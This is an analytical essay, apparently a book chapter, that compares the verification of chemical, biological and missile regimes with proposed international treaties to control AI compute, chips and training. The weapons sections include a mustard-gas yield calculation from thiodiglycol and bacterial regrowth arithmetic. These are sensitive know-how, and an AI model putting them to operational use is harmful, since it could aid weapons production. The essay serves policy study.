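| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a discarded pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
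| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

These thresholds work differently from the IAEA's significant quantities, which start from what one bomb needs. A plant can use 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year without routine inspection. One step turns thiodiglycol into mustard gas, and if none were lost, the yield would follow from the weights of the two molecules:

10 tonnes × 159 ÷ 122 ≈ 13 tonnes of mustard gas

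That would fill more than 2,000 artillery shells. The government would still have to declare the plant, but inspectors from The Hague would not visit it. Lower thresholds would bring many more ordinary factories under the rules. They would also do little about terrorists, who need far less than an army does. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with a few kilograms of homemade sarin.

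### What companies would let inspectors see

Chemical companies had more to fear from inspectors than nuclear plant owners did. A trained chemist walking through a factory could learn which catalyst it uses, how hot it runs a reaction or how much it sells. Negotiators consulted the industry and held trial inspections, and the resulting rules put many limits on what inspectors may do.

A company gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection at a Schedule 2 plant. The inspection lasts no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and a site receives at most two a year. Inspectors concentrate on the declared plant. They can examine pipes, storage areas, control equipment and waste, but for the reaction vessels the annex lists only "the external aspect". If they ask to see another part of the site and no prior agreement covers it, the company can use "managed access", meaning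 it can cover equipment and put away papers. Confidentiality has a separate annex with the same legal force as the convention's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

Sampling is the best example of this compromise. An instrument that identifies every compound in a sample would reveal a company's trade secrets, so inspectors can run theirs in a restricted mode that compares the sample with a library of banned and listed chemicals and reports only the matches. This weakens the view that intrusive inspection is unworkable for a widely used technology, since a better instrument can reduce what an inspection exposes.

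The compromise weakens inspections. The UK government (2016) tells companies that an inspection essentially checks whether the site's declaration is accurate. IAEA inspections in Iraq before 1991 had the same weakness. Some governments have narrowed access further. The American law that implements the convention bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

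### The inspection nobody has requested

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention foresaw undeclared sites, so they let any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's 41-state executive council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. As written, this is stronger than any inspection provision in the NPT.

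No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without requesting one. One reason is that the accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. If an accuser is 80 per cent sure that a state is cheating, and inspectors would find proof at only 30 per cent of guilty sites after four and a half days of cleaning up, an inspection has a 24 per cent chance of finding proof.

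Chance of finding nothing = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76 per cent

Chance of cheating if they find nothing = 0.56 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 74 per cent

The accuser would be publicly embarrassed three times out of four, even though an inspection that finds nothing should barely change anybody's estimate. The accuser would also have to reveal some of its intelligence to choose the site, and might face a request in return. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but a potential cheater can see that no government has made one since 1997.

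### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden ones

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, which the NPT has not achieved for nuclear weapons. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and OPCW (2023) confirmed that this completed the destruction of 72,304 tonnes declared by all members. Inspectors verified the work well because they could count declared shells before they went into the furnace. It also helped that the owners no longer wanted the weapons much, since nuclear arms had made them militarily dispensable and the old shells were prone to leaking.

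Syria shows the limits of verifying only what a state declares. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by the following year. President Bashar al-Assad's forces then went on using chemical weapons, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts. Some of the attacks used chlorine, which is on none of the convention's schedules because waterworks everywhere depend on it. No accounting system would have caught this use of chlorine, but the attacks were still illegal because the convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose.

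OPCW inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years, partly because their samples contained traces of undeclared chemicals. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state. The decision needed a two-thirds majority and no state had a veto, so Russia could not protect its ally as it did in the Security Council. But the suspension did not make Assad reveal his weapons.

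The situation changed when Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports information pointing to more than 100 others. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets. Members restored Syria's vote that July, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August, inspectors watched 42 munitions being destroyed, the first destroyed in Syria since 2014. The work may now slow because members, above all the United States, have paid their dues late and the OPCW is short of money.

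Russia is a harder case, because it is powerful and its government has not fallen. It finished destroying its declared stock of nearly 40,000 tonnes in 2017. A few months later, in 2018, attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blames Russia. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* also accuses Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny twice, with Novichok in 2020 and "highly likely" with the toxin epibatidine in 2024. Russia denies the accusations. Members added Novichok agents to the schedules, which list what inspectors look for, only with effect from June 2020, about two years after the Salisbury attack.

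Britain and Ukraine also accuse Russian troops of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield. The convention lets police use these agents on crowds but forbids their use as a method of warfare. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national investigation. The OPCW's staff have confirmed that the investigation's methods meet OPCW standards, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, and Britain wants the OPCW to identify who was responsible. Russia lost its seat on the executive council in 2023 but has kept its vote. Inspectors can establish the facts in such a case, but the other members decide how to respond, and they have so far been much gentler with Russia than with Syria.

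### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and has more than 185 members. It also bans by purpose, allowing members to hold germs and toxins only of kinds and in amounts that have a peaceful justification. But it requires no declarations and created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. Only Russia has done so, in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine, and the council rejected its request for an investigation.

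The United States could accept an unverified ban on biological weapons because it had already given up its own programme in 1969, having decided that a nuclear power gained little from them. The Soviet Union drew the opposite conclusion. Within two years of signing the ban, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a weapons programme. At its height, the Soviet effort employed tens of thousands of people.

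In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. In 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

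### Why bacteria defeat accounting

Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that plutonium does not multiply. Whatever entered the plant has either left or is still there, apart from small and predictable changes. Bacteria are different. Suppose a laboratory correctly declares one gram of a bacterium that doubles every hour in a fermenter with enough food. Producing 10 kg takes:

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings, or a little over 13 hours

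A single cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would need about 53 hours. An inspector who measured the opening stock perfectly would therefore know almost nothing about next week's stock. Inspectors also have no useful significant quantity to look for, since one living cell is enough to grow a new stock, and a scientist could remove a few cells without changing any figure in the ledger.

Verified destruction also means less for biological weapons than for chemical ones. A state that destroyed 72,000 tonnes of nerve and mustard gas would have to rebuild an industry to replace them. But if it destroyed 99.9999 per cent of its anthrax, it could regrow the stock in 20 doublings, which would take less than a day at the same rate. Some dangerous organisms, including anthrax, also live in soil, so no supplier controls access to them.

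Inspectors could still count equipment. An army that wants biological weapons in bulk needs large fermenters, dryers and a way to fill munitions. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, for example, had 20,000-litre fermenters. Makers of vaccines and antibiotics use similar vessels, so inspectors would have to judge whether a plant has a plausible reason for its size and safety precautions. They would have no fixed threshold like the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards, and the method would be much less useful for detecting a small programme.

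### The abandoned protocol and the current draft

Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that focused on equipment and sites. States would have declared vaccine plants, biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories, accepted visits to them and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. The talks stopped after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets without catching cheats.

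Some experience supported the American objection. Under a 1992 agreement, American, British and Russian experts were to visit one another's biological sites, and the Russians asked to see plants of the American drug company Pfizer. The arrangement broke down in mutual suspicion within a few years. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits could be useful without proving compliance, because a cheat would have to keep inventing explanations. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. However, they knew where to go only because Pasechnik had told the British. Visits seem most useful when they follow up intelligence, and the protocol's supporters were probably right that such visits are better than none.

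Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By December 2025 its delegates had agreed on about half of a draft report (CBW Events, 2025). After the August 2026 session they had agreed on 93.5 per cent, but *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the group adopted only a procedural record of the meeting. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December.

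The percentage overstates the result because the group works by consensus. If members fail to agree on the whole document, none of them is bound by the parts they accepted. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two states that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned wording on legally binding verification, while China called in November 2025 for a binding protocol. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences. Exporters resist this, much as they do in the nuclear trade.

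Agreement on the draft would not bring inspectors either. It would create one body for scientific advice, another for technical cooperation, and a further group to discuss verification. But Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates already wonder privately whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice.

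### Missiles and the 500 kg line

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an understanding among suppliers, not a treaty. Seven Western governments announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It does not forbid anyone to own missiles. Members agree to a "strong presumption of denial" when a buyer asks for a missile or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains. Each government decides on its own exports, and there are no inspections.

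The founders chose 500 kg because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much, and 300 km because a shorter-range missile would seldom reach an enemy's main cities. The regime helped to stop some programmes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing a missile called Condor II with help from West German and Italian companies. The project ran into trouble as the suppliers tightened their controls, and Argentina gave it up in the early 1990s, although American pressure and a shortage of money also contributed. The limit also shaped legal sales. Russia, a member, developed the BrahMos cruise missile with India and kept its range to 290 km. The two countries extended the range after India joined the regime in 2016.

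The MTCR did much less to restrain suppliers outside it. North Korea sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria, and Iran and Pakistan later built their own. A supplier cartel works only while its members control the supply, and rocket technology was already old when the MTCR began.

Drones then made the line hard to defend. The rules treated a large surveillance drone as a missile because it can carry 500 kg for 300 km, but they never covered crewed fighters such as the F-16, which can carry a nuclear bomb further. In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat selected drones slower than 800 km/h as part of a less restricted category, and the Biden administration kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing drone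 exports as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact* (2025) reports that the change opened the way to selling Saudi Arabia more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

Defenders of the first change have a good argument. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* points out that many drones meet the technical definition but pose no threat of nuclear delivery. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes much further, saying that selective exports of American missiles and drones are part of the solution to today's threats. But the United States reinterpreted a shared rule by itself, and any other member can now do the same for its own products. Speed is also a poor way to separate drones from cruise missiles. The German V-1 flying bomb of 1944, the first cruise missile used in war, flew at only about 640 km/h, and Washington had to exclude cruise missiles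 from its 2020 change separately.

The weapons that have since mattered most in Ukraine carry less than the 500 kg payload limit. Iran's Shahed-136 drone carries roughly 50 kg for well over 1,000 km. Half a tonne of ordinary explosive can easily be split between ten such drones, but a nuclear warhead cannot, so 500 kg remains a reasonable limit for nuclear delivery.

### Four regimes side by side

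| | NPT | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 191 | 193 | More than 185 | 35 |
| **What is forbidden** | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all but five members | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Making or keeping biological weapons | Nothing outright; members normally refuse certain exports |
| **What is counted** | Kilograms of nuclear material | Declared weapons and quantities of chemicals | Nothing | Range and payload |
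| **Who inspects** | IAEA | OPCW | Nobody | Nobody |
| **What happened** | Nine states have weapons; one member announced its withdrawal and tested | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles; Syria hid weapons and used them | The Soviet Union built a vast secret programme | Some programmes stopped; outsiders sold missiles; drones blurred the limit |

Almost every state belongs to each of the three treaties, and each treaty has had members that cheated. A state that intends to cheat gives up little by joining, and membership may even provide cover, as it did for the Soviet Union. Membership figures are therefore a poor measure of compliance, although diplomats often quote them as a sign of success.

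Counting helped inspectors in North Korea and Syria show that a declaration was false, because they had measurements to compare it with, but it did not lead them to what was missing. Finding that took a lost war in Iraq and a change of government in Syria. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, inspectors would have struggled even to show that a declaration was false, and other states had to depend on defectors, an accident and their own intelligence agencies.

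Norms can restrain states in some ways that inspectors cannot. The Soviet Union had to hide its biological weapons, and a hidden arsenal does little to frighten an enemy. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping such weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators feared. That may be right, but the same doubt applies as to the claims for the NPT, because most governments may never have wanted the weapons. The American decision to renounce them in 1969 came before the convention and rested largely on a judgment about their military usefulness.

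Intelligence can also report weapons that do not exist. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after claiming that it had chemical and biological weapons, including mobile germ laboratories that an Iraqi defector had described. UN inspectors had been back in the country for months and had found no such weapons, and after the invasion it became clear that the laboratories had never existed. The United States overrode the inspectors, but they had produced evidence in Iraq's favour that other governments could weigh. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate that could do the same for a wrongly accused government.

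## What an AI version of the treaty would have to control

Nuclear inspectors can measure fissile material, but inspectors of biological laboratories would have nothing comparable to measure. An AI treaty would have the same advantage as the nuclear treaty only if AI developers need something scarce, countable and visible.

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how it responds. Developers set the weights through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process text and other data and gradually adjust the weights. Developers call the processing this takes compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts training compute at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵, ten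 thousand times more, for GPT-4.

### Five candidates for the part of fissile material

Chips are the usual first choice for controls because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California use these figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to support a draft treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Belfield adds that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

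Factories can also number and count chips. Chips are useful for only a few years, so a state that loses access to new ones falls behind, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years. But chips give off no radiation that border guards could detect.

Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs at least 70 megawatts, and its buildings and power lines show up in satellite images. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find centres with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about centres with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

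Weights are much harder to control. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive that a person can carry in a pocket. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without training it. Weights therefore resemble bacteria more than plutonium, because a thief needs only one sample to make more. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop cybercrime gangs or disloyal employees. If a developer publishes the weights, as with open-weight models, anyone can download them and guarding the original file no longer helps.

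Algorithms, the methods of training, are ideas that spread through papers and through people who change jobs. Governments could keep track of the technical staff at the leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 of them, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Governments have some experience with this kind of work, since the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics.

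| | Scarce | Countable | Visible | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes, by weight | Large plants are, small ones are not | Yes, in a fixed amount |
| AI chips | Yes, for now | Yes, one by one | Only in large groups | Yes, in a shrinking number |
| Large data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the largest training runs |
| Weights | Until someone publishes or steals them | No | No | Yes, to run a model |
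| Algorithms | Only while secret | No | No | Yes, though others may work as well |
| Skilled people | At the top | Roughly | Partly | Yes, but others can learn |

Chips gathered in large data centres are the best candidate for control, though they are closer to centrifuges than to uranium. Chips do the arithmetic that produces a file of model weights, much as centrifuges do the separative work that produces enriched uranium. The comparison fails in two ways. Weights can be copied, unlike uranium, and the arithmetic needed for a given AI capability keeps shrinking, while physics fixes the separative work needed for a kilogram of uranium at a given enrichment.

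### What the proposals would do

Belfield would let companies keep building more powerful models under supervision. National regulators would require them to report training runs above a threshold (initially 10²⁶ FLOP), assess the risks beforehand, and open their data centres to audits. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check the regulators. A Secure Chips Agreement would be the equivalent of the NPT, with a registry tracking the ownership of each advanced chip. States without a certified regulator could not import these chips, so access to them would be the reward for joining, as civilian nuclear technology is under Article IV.

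Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies pool their largest training runs in one public-private project. That could make the work more secure, but only a small group of countries would have the technology, which is the oldest complaint about the NPT.

Other proposals would stop training above some limit. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the measures a cap would need. Manufacturers could build chips with a tamper-proof limit on the operations they perform, or chips that need a licence to keep working. Sellers would check who their customers are, and governments could limit production. Some of these measures, especially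 the changes to hardware, are not ready to use, according to the paper.

Scher and colleagues go furthest, with fifteen articles and numerical limits. They would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the 3 × 10²⁴ the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

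The limits on chips and on training fit together. With realistic but optimistic settings, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so for 16 of them:

Time to reach 10²² FLOP ≈ 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 7 days

Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP ≈ 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 2 years

A cheat with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model quickly but would need two years to reach the ban.

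The MIRI draft also repairs a weakness of the NPT that allowed North Korea to keep its reactor when it left. Under the draft, a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

The draft's weak point is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory, because a challenge inspection needs a consensus of the executive council and those two countries would be its first members. A challenge is much harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues rely on each power's intelligence services to make up for this weakness, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missiles.

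In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. They would deny advanced AI only to "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers would need a licence for each transfer of high-end chips, and officials would visit buyers to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it, so manufacturers could make it shut down in the wrong country. Governments would agree never to allow the release of weights for a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

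| | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Supervised development | The ability to halt large training runs | A halt on the way to superintelligence | Denial to rogue actors, stalemate between great powers |
| **Compute limit** | Scrutiny above 10²⁶ FLOP | A threshold that experts revise | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
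| **Chips** | Registry, and imports only for certified states | Built-in limits, registry, production caps | Declared sites for clusters above 16 H100s | Licences and location checks |
| **Last resort** | Loss of access to chips | Fines and seizure | Sabotage or military strikes | Sabotage or military strikes |

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to restrain each other without a treaty. A government that saw a competitor approaching superintelligence would fear that the competitor would either dominate it or lose control of the AI. It would spy on the project, then secretly sabotage the training, then openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Knowing this, no government would try for a monopoly. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction,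 and argue that the AI superpowers are already in this position.

The paper plausibly describes what frightened governments might do, but its account of stability is less convincing. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a training run becomes threatening gradually, and the paper lists how to define escalation thresholds among the problems without a tidy solution. Even a missile strike that destroyed the chips would leave intact any copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

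The strikes on Iran's nuclear plants are also a warning, because inspectors lost track of the uranium afterwards. A government that expected attacks on its data centres would have a similar reason to hide them. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost far more. Their argument holds as long as a dangerous project needs a very large data centre.

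Scher and colleagues would write the threat of force into the treaty. Members could take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to air strikes, against anyone pursuing superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The council would review each attack only after it had happened.

### A threshold that moves

All limits on compute face the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, then:

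Operations needed after three years = 10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The last column of the table shows how many H100s could finish the job in 90 days at the speed assumed above.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 18 |

In six years, the hardware the project needs shrinks from a data centre that intelligence services could probably find to a cluster barely above the size that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The amount of plutonium that nuclear inspectors look for stays fixed at 8 kg.

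The date at which a limit fails depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, and that rate is uncertain. If efficiency triples each year, developers can train the capability without breaching the 10²⁴ ban after 4.2 years. If it doubles each year, this takes 6.6 years, and with a fivefold annual gain it takes 2.9. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two years of average progress. A cap on compute might slow these improvements, because researchers test many ideas on large clusters, but nobody knows by how much.

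Regulators could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel cut it whenever a new model uses less compute to match an older model's scores on a broad set of tests. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately, but the council must agree for a change to last beyond 30 days.

The limit could in principle be lowered, but each cut would affect more people with ordinary reasons to own chips. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below a single H100 in about two and a half years to remain as effective. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring those computers would be feasible or desirable.

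The draft would therefore also prohibit research on making general-purpose training much more efficient, on better AI chips, and on training methods that spread a run across many small sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. This goes far beyond the NPT, whose Article IV encourages scientific exchange. Since 1946, however, the United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created.

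The research ban matters most, because without it the compute limits would work for only a few years. It is also the hardest part to check. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Those methods might uncover a large laboratory, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with commonly available hardware would be much harder to catch. A cap on compute could therefore work for several years, but its supporters have not shown how to make it permanent.

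### How far the followers trail

A limit on the leading developers also achieves little if others are close behind. Scher and colleagues, citing data from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

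DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so where a company like it is the nearest follower, six months is also roughly how long it takes for a new capability to become public. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on benchmark scores, which developers can train for, and because companies may keep their best models private. A model can also match the leaders at programming but trail them in biology, and only the lag in the dangerous skill matters for a treaty.

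Once a model's weights are published, they cannot be recalled. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. They accept in their draft that people will keep using these models, and would ban only further training above 10²³ FLOP. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in about 73 days.

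A regime aimed at terrorists would have to stop developers from publishing dangerous models, even if it also controlled chips, because a group that can download a model only has to run it, which takes far less hardware than training. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the public release of the weights of such models potentially a far greater threat than their theft by a rival superpower.

### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

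Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University object in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology, that governments cannot exclude others from any of its inputs, and that its strategic value grows gradually.

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry and in much ordinary military work. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI has no equivalent to the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. On the nuclear side, for example, partners in American agreements with nearly 50 countries get reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

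Supporters of controls reply that they want to supervise a few very large training runs, not AI in general. Belfield's scheme would focus on the five to ten largest companies. The line between civilian and military uses of nuclear technology is also less sharp than the Bulletin article suggests, since most of the enrichment work for a bomb is done by the time uranium is enriched enough for a reactor.

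Engineers might even be able to build data centres that can run AI models but not train them. With the algorithms of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let a data centre serve customers but not train a new system. Scher and colleagues note that some newer models improve by doing more computation while they run, so controls on training would cover less of what makes models better.

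Inspecting a widely used technology still exposes too much other information, the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI program could examine code on site and report only whether it complied, much as OPCW instruments report only banned or listed chemicals. They call the idea speculative. Until somebody builds such a tool and rivals trust it, the objection is strong against inspecting military data centres but much weaker against reporting rules for a handful of companies.

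On excludability, Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. They expect Chinese firms to match foreign chipmakers eventually, because export controls give those firms a reason to. They add that controlling the best chips achieves even less if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

Belfield's supplier counts are a fair answer for now, since the chip trade is more concentrated than the trade in nuclear equipment. Nuclear controls are also imperfect. Khan's network got around them, and Kemp found that nearly any state could build a simple centrifuge. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls gain time, so the disagreement over chips is partly about how much time they gain and how to use it. Their point about copying is harder to answer, because every new nuclear state has had to produce or obtain its own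 fissile material, whereas one successful theft or release of weights can supply everyone.

The third objection is that even a single crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could change this, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would set the limit well below the point where danger is likely, because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system.

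States have set limits on a continuous scale before. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the tonnage of warships, and a 1974 agreement limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both limits were somewhat arbitrary, but governments could still negotiate them. An arbitrary limit is harder to defend when it falls every year and costs companies money, so the objection that an AI limit would be arbitrary is more about how long it would last than whether states could agree to it.

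Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That approach suits most uses of AI, but it would do little about a government that trained a dangerous system in secret, which is the case the nuclear-style proposals are meant to address.

### What a poor match can still teach

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She argues that critics who usually object that the two technologies differ too much overlook most of the ways researchers use the comparison. Some researchers borrow concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined models of arms races and patent races and found that investing in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems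 sooner.

Other works in the review draw warnings from nuclear history. Several cite the failed Baruch Plan as a reason not to propose rules that lock in one country's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead. A third use of this history is to widen the range of ideas that people take seriously, since governments discussed international ownership of nuclear plants in 1946.

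Hatz is right that a comparison can be useful where it fails, but we can't tell from her sample how often it is. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or making recommendations, which excluded many of its critics. A borrowed concept can also mislead. The name "mutual assured malfunction" suggests a standoff as stable as mutual assured destruction, but it isn't evidence of that stability.

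Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean.

### Where control stands

Existing controls are national and cover only parts of the problem. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries, but China has its own growing supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. The smuggling that Horowitz and Kahn mention will also matter more as algorithms improve. On the threefold estimate, in three years a few hundred smuggled chips could do what takes 13,000 today.

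Chips that enforce rules themselves are still only planned. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop security features that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. More than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress. The EU's AI Act uses compute thresholds, as a former American executive order did, but these determine which models get extra scrutiny and do not cap anything.

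The United States and China took a small diplomatic step in September 2026 when they announced a dialogue on AI. That month Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to pace the development of its most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Such calls matter because each company has a commercial reason not to slow down alone, but the calls are not binding.

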